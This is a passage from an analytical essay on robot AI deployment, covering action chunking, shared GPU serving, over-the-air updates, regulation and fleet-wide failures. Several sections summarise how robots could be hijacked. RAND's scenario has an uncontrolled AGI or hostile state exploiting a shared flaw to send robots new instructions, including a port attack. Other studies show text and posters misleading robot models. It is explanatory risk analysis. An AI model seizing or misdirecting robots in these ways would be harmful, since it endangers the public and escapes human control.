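The original method also needs extra computation for every chunk. A newer version, which Pixel uses, moves this work into training. Developers simulate delays and show the model the first few commands, so that it learns to produce only the rest. Pixel's software also records the robot's position when it sends a request. If the policy's answer is to move the hand 10 centimetres forward, but the robot has rolled 3 centimetres forward by the time the answer arrives, the software can use the recorded position to aim for the original spot instead of one 3 centimetres beyond it.

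*FutureRTC* (2026) goes further by predicting what the cameras and joint sensors will show when the new chunk takes effect. The policy then works from this prediction instead of the old picture, and developers don't have to change the policy. The prediction can account for the robot's own movements, because the robot's software already has the commands, but it is much less likely to anticipate a glass that slips after the last picture.

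### What a chunk can't hide

An object that falls for t seconds drops by

½ × g × t²

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. In 0.25 seconds it falls about 31 centimetres. A robot that depends on a new chunk to react can't begin to catch the object before then, however smoothly its arm is moving. *FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier work on real-time control for this reason, as most of it improved the smoothness between chunks and often overlooked how quickly a robot reacts.

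The reaction time is usually longer than the delay, because the object rarely slips just as the robot sends a picture. Suppose the robot sends one every 25 steps, or every 0.83 seconds. On average, 0.42 seconds pass before the next picture and the reply takes another 0.25, for a total of 0.67 seconds. The object could fall 2.2 metres in that time, so it would already be on the floor. Moving the model on board would hardly help, because it might save only 20 milliseconds of network time. Sending a picture every ten steps would reduce the average reaction time to 0.42 seconds, even with the same remote server.

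How much the delay matters depends on the job. A shirt stays still while the robot waits, but a car on a motorway travels about 7.5 metres in a quarter of a second. Some fast reactions don't need the large model. An on-board controller can tighten a gripper when a sensor detects slipping, or stop an arm that meets unexpected resistance, without knowing what the object is.

### Sharing GPUs in a factory

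Jiang and colleagues argue that factories should give up the usual practice of pairing each robot with its own computer. Their system, ROSA, lets many robots share a pool of data-centre GPUs. They expect gains in speed, battery life and hardware use.

The speed gain comes largely from memory. Each time a model runs, the processor has to read its weights, which takes at least

N × b / B seconds

where N is the number of weights, b the bytes per weight and B the number of bytes the processor can read per second. DreamZero is a robot model that predicts future camera views along with actions, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists it on its physical AI blog at 14 billion weights. At two bytes each, they occupy 28 gigabytes. A computer that reads 280 gigabytes a second needs at least 0.1 seconds to go through them once. Jiang and colleagues compare the Jetson Thor, a computer that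 NVIDIA makes for robots, with the B100, a data-centre GPU of the same generation. The B100 can read memory 29 times as fast, which would cut 0.1 seconds to less than 4 milliseconds.

The difference grows for a planner that writes out its reasoning, because it reads the weights again for each word or part of a word. Writing fifty of these words or parts would take at least 5 seconds on the slower machine and less than 0.2 seconds on the faster one. By comparison, a well-designed Wi-Fi 7 network adds less than 5 milliseconds, according to measurements that Jiang and colleagues cite.

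The gain in battery life could also be large. Jiang and colleagues give the example of Figure AI's humanoid, Figure 02, which has a 2.25-kilowatt-hour battery and runs for about five hours. It therefore draws about 450 watts on average, and its two GPUs use up to half of that. Without them, the robot could run for up to ten hours, though the radio and the remaining computer would reduce that. This is a best case, and ROSA's developers did not test it.

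A shared GPU also does more work, because it can serve other robots while one carries out its movements, when a dedicated GPU would be idle. It can also read the model's weights once for a whole batch of requests. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, batches of 16 let a GPU handle three to four times as many requests to the action model, although each request took longer.

### How ROSA decides who waits

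A factory robot may need several models, each with its own deadline. The most demanding task in Jiang and colleagues' tests, assembling a kit of parts, used four:

| Model | Weights | How often it runs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model | 3 billion | After every 0.2 seconds of movement | 0.2 seconds |
| Planner | 7 billion | Once per ten runs of the action model | 2 seconds |
| Safety checker | 3 billion | Twice a second | 0.5 seconds |
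| Progress monitor | 7 billion | Every two seconds | 2 seconds |

ROSA's scheduler first gives the safety checker and the progress monitor the fewest GPUs that let them meet their deadlines, since running them more often doesn't get more parts assembled. It then looks for the highest rate of actions that the remaining GPUs can support. It tries a rate, uses measured timings to check whether some combination of models, batch sizes and robots fits, and moves up or down accordingly. The robots' own cycle sets an upper limit on the rate:

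f ≤ 1 / (t + L₁ + L₂/n)

Here t is the time the robot spends moving, L₁ the delay of the action model, L₂ the delay of the planner and n the number of action runs per plan. With 32 robots, the median L₁ was about 0.084 seconds. If t were 0.2 seconds, L₂ 0.7 seconds and n 10, each robot could manage at most 1 / (0.2 + 0.084 + 0.7/10), or about 2.8 actions a second. The scheduler sets a maximum rate at which the robots may send requests.

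On eight GPUs, 32 simulated robots completed 89.4 actions a second within the deadlines, or 2.8 each. When the GPUs were divided equally among the four models and the robots sent requests as fast as they could, a queue built up and no actions met the deadlines. With 64 robots sending requests without a limit, the system completed 145.5 actions a second, but only 24.8 met the deadlines. ROSA's limit raised that to 78.8. With only eight robots, no queue formed, and the equal division did slightly better than ROSA.

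Jiang and colleagues report that sharing GPUs among robots, using their system ROSA, gave a 12-fold gain in productivity over dedicated GPUs. In the dedicated setup, each robot had one GPU for each of its four models, so eight GPUs could serve only two robots. Together, those two robots completed 7.4 actions a second, or 3.7 each, compared with 2.8 per robot under ROSA. With the same number of GPUs, sharing made the factory far more productive overall, but each robot worked about a quarter more slowly.

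The comparison also provides little evidence about on-board computers, because both sides used the same data-centre GPUs. The simulated robots replayed recorded images, so a late action had no physical consequences. Jiang and colleagues also ran the system from end to end on one real arm, but they report no success rates for that test. They work mainly for NVIDIA, which sells the hardware for both approaches.

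ROSA also makes its robots stand still while the action model runs. Jiang and colleagues chose this because acting on old pictures can reduce accuracy. At 2.8 actions a second, with each action taking 0.2 seconds of movement, the robots would be moving only 56% of the time. Overlapping movement and computation would use the robots better, if methods such as FutureRTC can keep the movements accurate.

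### Is the on-board computer a binding limit?

A data centre can run a model too large to fit in a robot. This makes the robot more capable only if the larger model does the job better, and for handling objects it often isn't clear that it does. Black Forest Labs' robot model, for example, beat the previous best open model on the RoboLab benchmark with less than half as many weights and ran up to 3.95 times as fast.

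Developers are also getting better at shrinking models. On December 4, 2026, Multiverse Computing presented Ash, two compact versions of π0.5. EconoTimes, in *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026), reports that they are about 60% smaller, ran on an on-board computer where the original ran out of memory, and scored higher in simulated tasks. *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), on the AI-written news site Barlark, reports that the computer had 8 gigabytes of memory, of which Ash used about 2.9, and that Ash made roughly four decisions a second at about 5 joules each. This works out to about 20 watts, a small fraction of what Figure 02's GPUs draw. Most of the higher score came from additional training, since a full-size model with similar training did about as well. Shrinking the model therefore did little harm to its performance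 in these tests, but nobody has yet compared the versions on a physical robot.

The computers inside robots and their software are also improving. In July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *让VLA真正跑上机器人* (2026) that a Peking University team had used its open-source Jetson-PI software to raise the control frequency on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin computer 8.66-fold. In August, NVIDIA doubled the computing power of its entry-level robot computer with the Jetson Orin Nano 2 (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia doubles compute for entry-level edge robotics with Jetson Orin Nano 2*).

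The limit still matters for the cheapest robots and the most capable models. A very cheap robot may have almost no computing power. Barlark reports that one version of Ash took 7.1 seconds per decision on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. The most capable reasoning models plan well and cope well with new situations, but Black Forest Labs notes that their size and delay limit their practical use in robots. The split arrangement suits these models best, because a planner can take two seconds to decide that the screws go in before the manual. For a robot that folds towels all day, the quality of the training data probably matters more than the size of its computer.

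### When the connection drops

When the connection fails, a robot that depends on a server has only the rest of its current chunk of actions left to carry out. At 30 steps per second, a 50-step chunk provides at most 1.67 seconds of movement, based on an increasingly old picture. After that, the robot's own computer has to determine what the robot does. It also has to detect the failure, since a server that has gone down can't report it.

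ROSA's users write these rules in advance. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, a robot whose action model misses a deadline stops and sends the request again. If only the planner is late, the robot can continue with the last plan. After three missed deadlines in a row, it stops and calls a person. If the safety checker issues a warning, the robot stops and plans again, and after ten such attempts in a row it also calls a person. The factory can keep spare GPUs with the weights already loaded, so that if the GPU serving a robot fails, a spare one supplies the next chunk.

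Stopping is safe for most robot arms, but not for every machine. A humanoid that froze mid-step would fall over, so the controller that keeps it balanced has to be on board. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has to put it down first, and a car in the fast lane has to reach the side of the road. The more dangerous it is to stop, the more of the thinking has to happen on board, however large the data centre is.

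Connections fail even at a well-equipped site. Of the 30 faults during the 96-robot run, 19 began with a computing or network problem, such as a full memory or an interrupted connection. They affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes. The other robots kept working in most cases, although a failure of the shared servers could stop a whole fleet.

The fourth premise is therefore false as a general claim. A robot can use a model far too large for its body and save battery power, as long as the task tolerates a delay of a few tenths of a second. But it then depends on a network, the servers and whoever runs them. The operator can cut off the service, raise the price or replace the model without touching the robot.

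This dependence is useful to people who see the body as a safeguard, because a cloud-controlled robot runs out of commands within seconds of being disconnected from its server. Disconnection doesn't stop a robot that carries its own model. The warning in the LessWrong essay that smaller and cheaper models remove natural limits on AI applies here, since models like Ash remove this limit. But even for cloud-controlled robots, the safeguard is in the data centre rather than the body, and it protects people only if whoever controls the connection is willing to cut it.

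## What can be changed in a deployed fleet from a distance, and by whom?

An operator can also use a robot's connection to change the robot, through an over-the-air update that delivers new software or weights over a network. In November 2026, the Chinese company Noetix Robotics changed its humanoid robot Bumi so that one user could control several Bumis together, and the robots needed no new parts. The fifth premise begins with the claim that nobody alters a robot from a distance once it is built, which is false of robots that accept updates. The claim is true of some machines, such as certain buses from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. A mechanic has to plug into each of these buses to change its software.

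### From the server to the robot

Update systems differ between manufacturers, but a well-designed one works roughly as follows:

1. **Build and test.** Engineers put the new code or weights in a file and try it in a simulator and on their own robots.
2. **Sign.** A program computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature.
3. **Release in stages.** The server offers the file to a small part of the fleet first, and to the rest if nothing goes wrong.
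4. **Verify.** Each robot checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer stored in it. It also refuses to download any version older than its own, so that an attacker can't reinstall one with a known flaw.
5. **Install.** The robot writes the new version next to the old one and switches over when it restarts, ideally while parked and charging.
6. **Check and roll back.** The robot tests its motors, sensors and connection. If a test fails, it restarts with the old version, which is still in its memory.

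The signature check is a calculation:

Verify(K, h(file), s) = true

Each robot uses a public key to check the file's signature against the file's hash. Changing a single weight in the file changes the hash, so the check fails. If the check succeeds, somebody with the secret key signed the file, but it may still be faulty or malicious. Anybody who steals the key, or who can order its holder to use it, can send software that every robot will accept.

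Staged release catches common faults better than rare ones. If a fault shows up in a fraction p of robots during the trial, the chance that a trial with n robots reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one robot in a thousand, a trial with 100 robots has a 9.5% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 3,000 has a 95% chance. A longer trial also helps, but an operator fixing a security hole may not want to wait.

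Rolling back an update restores the old software but doesn't undo physical damage, such as a broken plate. The robot's own tests can detect a dead camera in seconds, but not that a new policy packs phones slightly worse than the old one. Testing a phone-packing policy with 120 attempts, as Yu and colleagues did, would take one robot about eight hours. New weights can reach a robot in under a minute, so nobody can test every version on real robots if updates are sent that quickly.

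### Four ways to change what a robot does

Firmware, the low-level software that runs a robot's motors, sensors and radio, is only one of the things people can change from a distance.

| What changes | Example | Does the robot install anything? | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The limit on motor current | Yes | The manufacturer |
| Weights of an on-board policy | A better way to grip a cup | Yes | The manufacturer or the model's developer |
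| Instructions | "Pack the screws first" | No | The owner, and sometimes a bystander |
| A model on a server | Anything the policy does | No | Whoever runs the server |

Instructions are the easiest to change. Editing one line of π0.7's prompt, for example, can change how fast a robot works without changing its weights. Outsiders can also influence a robot's behavior without a secret key. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could write an instruction, or arrange a scene in front of the cameras, that leads a vision-language-action model to do something dangerous.

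Replacing a model on a server has the widest effect for the least effort. The operator loads new weights, and from the next request onwards every connected robot follows the new model's commands. The robot's signature check and self-tests don't protect against this, because the robot still receives only motor commands. It also has no old version to restore. The owner might not notice the change. Version labels on the replies, like those in the phone-packing experiment, help trace a fault, but whoever runs the server also writes the labels.

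### What an update can add to a body

Version 3.2.0 of Bumi's software is a fair example of the updates manufacturers send. According to Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026), Bumi can now play programmes from the audio service Ximalaya when asked aloud and dance in time to background music. Owners can switch off its voice responses from a phone, for example when using it in a classroom. When the battery falls below 5%, the robot starts to put itself into storage. Users can also program movements in the cloud and have several robots perform them together.

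All of this uses speakers, motors and a radio that Bumi already had. An update could teach such a robot another language or a new way to fold towels, but it can't lengthen an arm, enlarge a battery or put a touch sensor in a fingertip.

Strength is less clear-cut. The torque of an electric motor is roughly

τ = k × I

where k is a constant of the motor and I is the current. The firmware usually caps the current well below what would damage the motor. If the cap is 10 amperes and the motor can bear 15, an update can make the joint half as strong again. The same goes for limits on speed and on how far a joint may turn. Some limits that look physical are therefore settings, and a person standing next to the robot can't tell which ones. A hard-wired emergency stop is different. Pressing it breaks the circuit that powers the motors, and no software can close that circuit again. A stop button in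 a phone app offers no such guarantee.

### Two million cars

People who see updates as a safeguard can point to the car industry. In December 2023, Tesla recalled almost every car it had sold in the United States, according to Axios' *Tesla recalls 2M vehicles over software defect that affects Autopilot monitoring* (2023). The defect was in the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention while Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, helps to steer. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, some from the 2012 model year, according to Autobody News' *Tesla to Address NHTSA's 2 Million-Vehicle Autopilot Recall with OTA Update*, which takes the number from the recall report of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

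The remedy was a free download that added controls and alerts. At half an hour per car, mechanics would have needed about a million hours to do the same work. Cars built from midday on December 7 left the factory with the new version, according to Teslarati, and Tesla planned to send it to certain older cars first.

In May 2024, NHTSA demanded to know how Tesla had developed the remedy. The regulator doubted that it was adequate because Tesla had reported 20 more crashes (Fortune, 2024). An update can reach two million cars without solving the problem, especially when part of the problem is how drivers behave. But if the first correction is poor, remote updates also let the manufacturer send another one quickly.

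### The buses in the mountain

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, drove two electric buses, a three-year-old VDL and a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, into a mountain where no outside signals could reach them and examined their electronics. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL couldn't receive software over the air, but the Yutong could. Yutong also had access to the control system for its bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet.

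Yutong, which has about 850 buses in Norway according to EVMagz, replied that remote control was technically impossible. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control. This at least partly contradicts Ruter's finding about the power supply. Yutong describes how it uses the connection, whereas Ruter examined what the connection would permit. Ruter did not show that anybody could steer a bus from China, and ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* notes that maintenance is a legitimate reason for the manufacturer's access.

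Ruter kept the buses. Their systems are only loosely connected, and a single route links the critical ones to the outside world, so Ruter can isolate a bus quite easily. It began to install equipment that delays incoming signals and lets its staff examine an update before the bus receives it. It also announced firewalls and stricter requirements for future purchases, and it asked the national authorities for clear rules. Ruter wants these measures in place before a more integrated generation of buses arrives, because those will be harder to isolate.

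Under Ruter's arrangement, Yutong still writes the software, but Ruter decides when it is installed. This should work well against a sudden order to stop every bus. It would work less well against a hidden fault in an update that looks routine, and least well against a hidden fault in a robot's policy, since nobody can tell what an arm will do by reading five billion weights. Delaying every update also delays security fixes.

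### RAND's warning

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, makes the most detailed case that updates could turn robots against people. It warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary equipped with AI.

They first note that the world's robots, including self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots, far outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US government, who would have to protect the public from them. They then assume that robots will become more general, and they consider the dangerous ones to be those that can move about, handle objects with skill and carry a computer large enough for AGI. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will exist. If it does, they argue, a hostile state or an AGI beyond human control could exploit a weakness shared by many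 robots and send them all new instructions, which each robot would then carry out without further guidance.

The examples range from a drone that stalks one person to an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In the port attack, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks while driverless vehicles block the roads and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping.

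Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection. Manufacturers should first design robots to be safe when they malfunction, for example by moving to the side of the road, and then secure them against tampering and hacking. Laws should cover the remaining risks through liability, standards and some bans. Their suggested rules include limiting speed and torque, banning wireless signals from unauthorised sources, and banning AGI from writing or installing robot software without a person's approval. Robots would accept updates only at rest, through a cable at an authorised charging station.

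They also want robots to be specialised, because a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Robots that don't need hands wouldn't have them, and manufacturers would have to justify each extra ability. Restrictions would depend on the place, so a robot vacuum cleaner would be fine in most offices but not in the Oval Office. Weaponised general-purpose robots with AGI would be illegal in all civilian settings.

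They admit this would be expensive. The abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it worth buying, and a household that could have used one humanoid might need several simpler machines instead. They find few if any broad restrictions that wouldn't harm the economy. Bans would also be hard to enforce, because a company can comply with the wording while defeating the purpose, and inspectors couldn't keep up with millions of machines. They expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings, but they want the institutions in place early, while designs are still easy to change.

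### What could an update make today's robots do?

RAND's argument combines two groups of machines that barely overlap so far. Cars, drones and simple mobile robots number in the millions, while general-purpose robots are much rarer. About 15,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, according to *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026).

Cars are the more dangerous group by a wide margin. A moving body has a kinetic energy of

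½ × m × v²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A two-tonne car at 90 kilometres an hour has 625,000 joules, and a 40-kilogram humanoid walking at a metre per second has 20. The humanoid could still do harm by opening a valve or turning on a gas stove, but for that it needs a policy that works in a kitchen it has never seen. GE-Act 2.0's success rate of 44% in unfamiliar surroundings would be hopeless for a butler. It might be enough for somebody who has hijacked ten thousand robots and doesn't care which of them succeed.

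The port attack would take more than software, because people would have to obtain and load the explosives. Blocking the roads would be far easier, since the vehicles only have to stop, and Ruter found a possible way to make that happen in a bus already on sale. For the next few years, an attacker who stops a fleet at a bad moment is a more realistic threat than one who gives it a new mission.

Two of RAND's remedies look weaker once the model can run on a server. Leaving out the large on-board computer doesn't stop an advanced model from controlling a robot by radio, although it does mean that cutting the connection ends the attack. Updating robots by cable would block an intruder who attacks by radio, but not a malicious file signed with the manufacturer's key. It also wouldn't affect a hosted model, so the limits on wireless signals matter more. RAND's proposals make an exception for an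 encrypted link through which authorised people can take control of a robot. That link would be valuable in an emergency, but a capable attacker would try to capture it first.

### The rules so far

Road vehicles have the most developed rules. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and Regulation 156 requires them to protect updates, track software versions and make sure vehicles can recover from a failed update. The EU has applied both to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. Both regulations rely on the manufacturer to keep intruders out, so they are much less useful to a customer like Ruter, whose concern is the manufacturer's own access.

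Two EU laws cover other robots. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with software and a data connection. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, and from December 11, 2027 they must provide security updates, generally for at least five years. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety software against corruption, and some later changes to a machine, including digital ones, are grounds for a new safety assessment. It is unclear how this will work for a robot that receives new weights every few minutes. Perlo and colleagues argue that existing safety testing methods don't suit systems that keep learning, and that the Machinery Regulation's overlap with the EU's AI Act makes the requirements confusing.

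The United States has focused on where robots are made. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold, stopped approving new models of foreign-produced mobile robots. The FCC's public notice (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use data from such robots to "remotely commandeer" them. The agencies could cite past security failures, including one that gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The rule covers humanoids, robot dogs and robot lawnmowers, but exempts connected cars and fixed factory arms. It defines a robot's software to include the weights of an AI model. Shops may still sell models that were already approved, and owners may keep using them,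 according to an FCC fact sheet (2026).

Those older robots may also keep receiving updates. Under rules that the FCC adopted in 2025, its decision would have blocked even security patches for them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, suspends that effect until at least January 1, 2029 for software that protects consumers or keeps the devices working. The FCC restricted foreign robots because outsiders might take them over, but it left open the update channel, which a manufacturer could use to do that. This is defensible, since an unpatched robot is easier for everyone else to hijack, and the FCC had already made the same choice for drones and routers. Hardware changes need separate permission, which the FCC first gave for a robot in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

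Congress is considering further bans. In July 2026, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries (Cleary Trade Watch, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*, 2026). In October, the Senate still had its own committee version, which Cooper and Burke compare with the House text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A separate bill would ban the whole federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries*, 2026). A third would ban imports of any robot that a security review found to be a threat (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce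 Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots*, 2026). Beijing calls the FCC's measure protectionism, and Chinese companies do make most of the world's humanoids.

A robot's country of origin is a rough guide to who controls it. The FCC counts a robot as domestic if its manufacturer builds it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of its parts, a threshold that will rise in 2029. A robot built in Ohio could meet that test while a server abroad controls its movements. A robot built in Norway would need an exemption from the Department of War even if its owner approves every update.

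## Do robots that share a model fail together?

Robots that share a component, a model or a service can all fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The second half of the fifth premise, that a robot fails alone, is therefore true of a worn joint but not of every fault. On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). This was almost certainly a common-cause failure, because unrelated faults are very unlikely to stop that many taxis on the same evening.

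### What a fleet has in common

The model is only one of the things that can link robots' failures.

| Cause | What the robots share | Which robots fail |
|---|---|---|
| Worn joint | Nothing | One |
| Flaw in the weights | The policy | Those that meet a situation the policy handles badly |
| Server outage | Remote computers | All that depend on them |
| Stolen or faulty credential | The login system | All that the credential opens |
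| Situation absent from training, such as a flood | The policy and the surroundings | Those in the area |

Robots that share a flaw in their weights will fail together only if something triggers the flaw in many of them at once, such as a storm, a power cut or a faulty update. If ten thousand household robots run a policy that grips wet glasses too weakly, they will drop many glasses, but in different kitchens and at different times, depending on when somebody asks them to dry the dishes.

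### The mathematics of a bad day

Let each of N robots fail on a given day with probability p. The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are connected. What changes is how much the number varies from day to day. Each robot contributes p(1−p) to the variance. Each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of robots adds ρp(1−p), where ρ is the correlation between two robots' failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two robots always fail together. The total is

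variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

and the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is its square root. The table shows the results for p = 0.001.

| | Independent failures | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day, 10,000 robots | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation, 10,000 robots | 3 | 100 |
| Average failures a day, a million robots | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation, a million robots | 32 | 10,000 |

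A correlation of 0.1 sounds weak, but it means that if one robot fails, the chance that any other robot also fails that day is

p + ρ(1−p) ≈ 0.101

instead of 0.001. Enlarging the fleet doesn't average this out. When failures are independent, the daily number gets steadier relative to its average as the fleet grows, but with ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average.

A fleet of 10,000 robots would have almost exactly these figures if none failed on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 failed on the remaining day. Someone who watched the fleet for a month would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that the robots never fail.

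Sharing a policy can reduce a fleet's average number of failures but make its worst day worse. In an imaginary fleet of 10,000 robots, each robot has its own policy and fails independently on one day in 500. That fleet averages 20 failures a day and almost never has more than 40. In a second fleet of the same size, the robots pool their experience, and the better policy cuts ordinary failures to five a day. But once in 1,000 days a shared fault stops half the fleet, which adds an average of five failures a day, for a total of ten. The second fleet fails half as often, but about every three years 5,000 of its robots stop at once. That would be well worth accepting for vacuum cleaners, but it might not be for ambulances.

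### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its driverless cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026). Their software handled most of the dead signals. It treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

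Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for confirmation that it may proceed. From about 5 pm, the cars sent far more of these requests than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

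Even a small overload can produce long waits. Suppose each of 70 assistants needs half a minute per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If 150 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait more than two minutes.

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the area that day, and after more than 96% of those stops the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that this total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion or a stationary vehicle ahead. This means one stalled car can hold up others without any fault in their software.

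SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another on their way to the substation where the outage began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said that the surge in requests had also delayed its hotline answers. SFMTA concedes that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut itself.

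The cars failed together mainly because they shared a rule about when to ask for help and a small group of people who could give it, not because they shared model weights. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about which areas have lost power, so that they ask less often. It also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. Because one company controls every car, they all had the same fault, but Waymo could also fix it quickly. However, cars that ask less often rely more on their shared model, so if it misjudges some type of junction, a person is now less likely to catch the mistake.

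### Other robotaxi stoppages

The cars that stopped in Wuhan belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Wang writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers were stuck for hours and videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars, though no injuries were reported. Police blamed a "system failure". By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed anything more specific, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

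Industry analysts suspected that a problem with the cloud connection or the algorithms triggered a "safe stop" in each car, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). If they are right, every car did what its designers thought safest for a single car, but a hundred cars stopping together can block a city's traffic. The failure also delayed Baidu's competitors, because China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and resumed only after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June.

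Over the July 4 holiday in 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The fire was a local accident, but the flat batteries probably had a common cause, the holiday traffic. On November 18, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

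The best evidence of a flaw in the driving itself comes from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways on November 11 because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one incident, three Waymos drove into the same closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A weakness in a shared driving policy would look like this, although three human drivers might also follow one another into a badly marked closure.

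Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, even though the order covered only California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A human driver's mistake near San Francisco would hardly be a reason to keep taxis off the freeways in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars share a policy, so it makes sense to assume that the cars in Phoenix could make the same mistake.

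### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

A server fault can expose robots that are themselves working properly. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his robot vacuum cleaner, a DJI Romo, with a game controller. DJI's servers gave him access not only to his own machine but also to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could watch live video from strangers' homes and switch on the microphones. He could also put together floor plans, according to Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026).

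Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI says it had already found the problem in late January. The company fixed it with updates on February 8 and 10, and owners didn't have to do anything.

A single error in checking credentials gave access to vacuum cleaners in 7,000 homes, whereas a burglar would have to break into the homes one at a time. The robots' weight and motors had nothing to do with this failure, but their bodies did limit the possible damage, because a vacuum cleaner can film a bedroom but can't turn on a gas stove.

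### Can one input mislead several models?

An attacker without access to a server might still mislead robots through what they see or read. Robots with identical weights react to the same input in much the same way, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others in similar conditions.

Robots that run different models may also fail together, though this is less clear. Researchers in image recognition have known for more than a decade that a picture altered to mislead one model often misleads others. Robot policies may share this weakness, since many developers start with models that were trained on similar web data.

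Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, describes tests in which text alone, without hardware tampering, got a range of robots to do hazardous things, although they had refused openly malicious commands. This suggests that the weakness is widespread, but Barez doesn't report whether the same text worked on every robot, so the tests don't measure how well an attack transfers from one model to another. Alt and colleagues point to trials in which misleading text on posters and bags worked on real robots in varied light and from different distances and angles. A poster affects only the robots that pass it, however, so an attacker who wanted to mislead a whole fleet at once would also need a way to reach all of its robots.

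### Do shared weights multiply accidents?

Some AI safety researchers argue that shared weights turn local accidents into fleet-wide ones. A single robot's failure usually causes one injury or one crash, but robots with the same policy have the same blind spots, so a rare situation that makes one robot fail can make them all fail. The researchers compare this to computers running identical code, where one hidden flaw can break every machine, and conclude that the risk grows faster than the number of robots in the fleet.

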